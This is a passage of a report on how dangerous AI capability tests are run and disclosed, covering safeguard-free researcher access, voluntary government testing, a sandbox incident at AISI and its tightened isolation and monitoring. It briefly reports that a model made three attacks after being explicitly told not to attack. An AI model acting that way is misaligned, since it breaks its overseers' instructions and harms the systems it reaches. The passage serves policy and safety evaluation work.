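OpenAI and Anthropic run programmes that switch off some safeguards for approved security researchers. Wang and colleagues used both programmes for ExploitGym. Ordinary users can't repeat those experiments, which reduces outside scrutiny. The team estimated the cost per task for every model except Mythos Preview, which Anthropic helped to test.

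Vetting can also fail. Bettelheim and Owens report that Anthropic disrupted five cases between December and August in which people used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic concluded that state actors of concern "routinely evade our access controls". That conclusion was about its commercial models, which have far more users than a small research programme, but a hostile government might put more effort into getting a dangerous test set.

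According to AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026), some developers of biological AI tools publish only part of their methods or data, both for commercial reasons and to limit misuse. AISI and SecureBio built a test of whether coding agents can recreate such tools from limited public information. If agents can, withholding the original gives less protection. The same would be true of a checker whose designers kept the program private but described it thoroughly in a paper.

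#### Governments and outside testers

A government institute can test a model before release without giving the public access to the model or the tests. AISI does this in the UK, and in August 2026 the White House finalised a framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*).

Both arrangements are voluntary. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that AISI has no legal power to demand access to models and depends on the companies' goodwill. A company that disliked a finding could refuse access next time, so a tester might be reluctant to criticise it openly. Bettelheim and Owens describe growing calls in the United States for government review to replace voluntary consultation.

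Government testers also make mistakes, as AISI did in July, and the public is even less likely to spot them when the tests are confidential. Outside review can help, and AISI is sharing its records of the incident with METR, an independent evaluator, for a separate investigation.

Shared standards could make confidential results easier to trust. In July 2026, a ten-member international network that includes the UK, the United States, Japan and Kenya completed its first guidance on good evaluation practice, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

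#### Isolation

After the incident, AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026) says that AISI then tightened its controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they run and reassessed how it designs them. It could then resume most of its testing. The incident disrupted some of the institute's work for about two months, while companies continued to develop new models.

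The Australian government published guidance in November for organisations that test AI models with reduced safeguards. *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) recommends limiting what an agent can reach, using login credentials that expire quickly and rehearsing an emergency shutdown. It also warns against relying only on instructions or a model's built-in safeguards. Mythos 5 made three attacks after it was explicitly instructed not to attack, which is good evidence for that warning.

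Isolation makes some tests less realistic. A real attacker can download tools and look things up, so a sealed test may understate what a model could do. AISI allowed internet access for that reason. It accepted this limit in its later Zero Energy test, which had no internet access, and the newest models still succeeded.

#### Reporting only totals

Evaluators can also publish success rates without the outputs behind them. For the July incident, AISI and Anthropic agreed that a few researchers at each organisation could read the full transcripts, while a larger group saw redacted versions. Järviniemi and colleagues based all their results on the full transcripts, so most readers have to trust their account of what the model did and why.

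That trust matters most when a result depends on judgement. If a checker compares a flag with a secret value, there is little to dispute about each pass, so readers lose less by seeing only the total.

The Australian guidance and AISI's new rules cover how to run dangerous tests safely. The people who make such tests have mostly decided for themselves whether to publish them or their results, and they have made different choices. Wang and colleagues published a step-by-step account of one successful browser attack, which worked only with several standard defences switched off. OpenAI published almost nothing about its experts' biological findings. Both choices are reasonable, because defenders can test their software against a described attack and repair it, while a described biological threat might take years to defend against.
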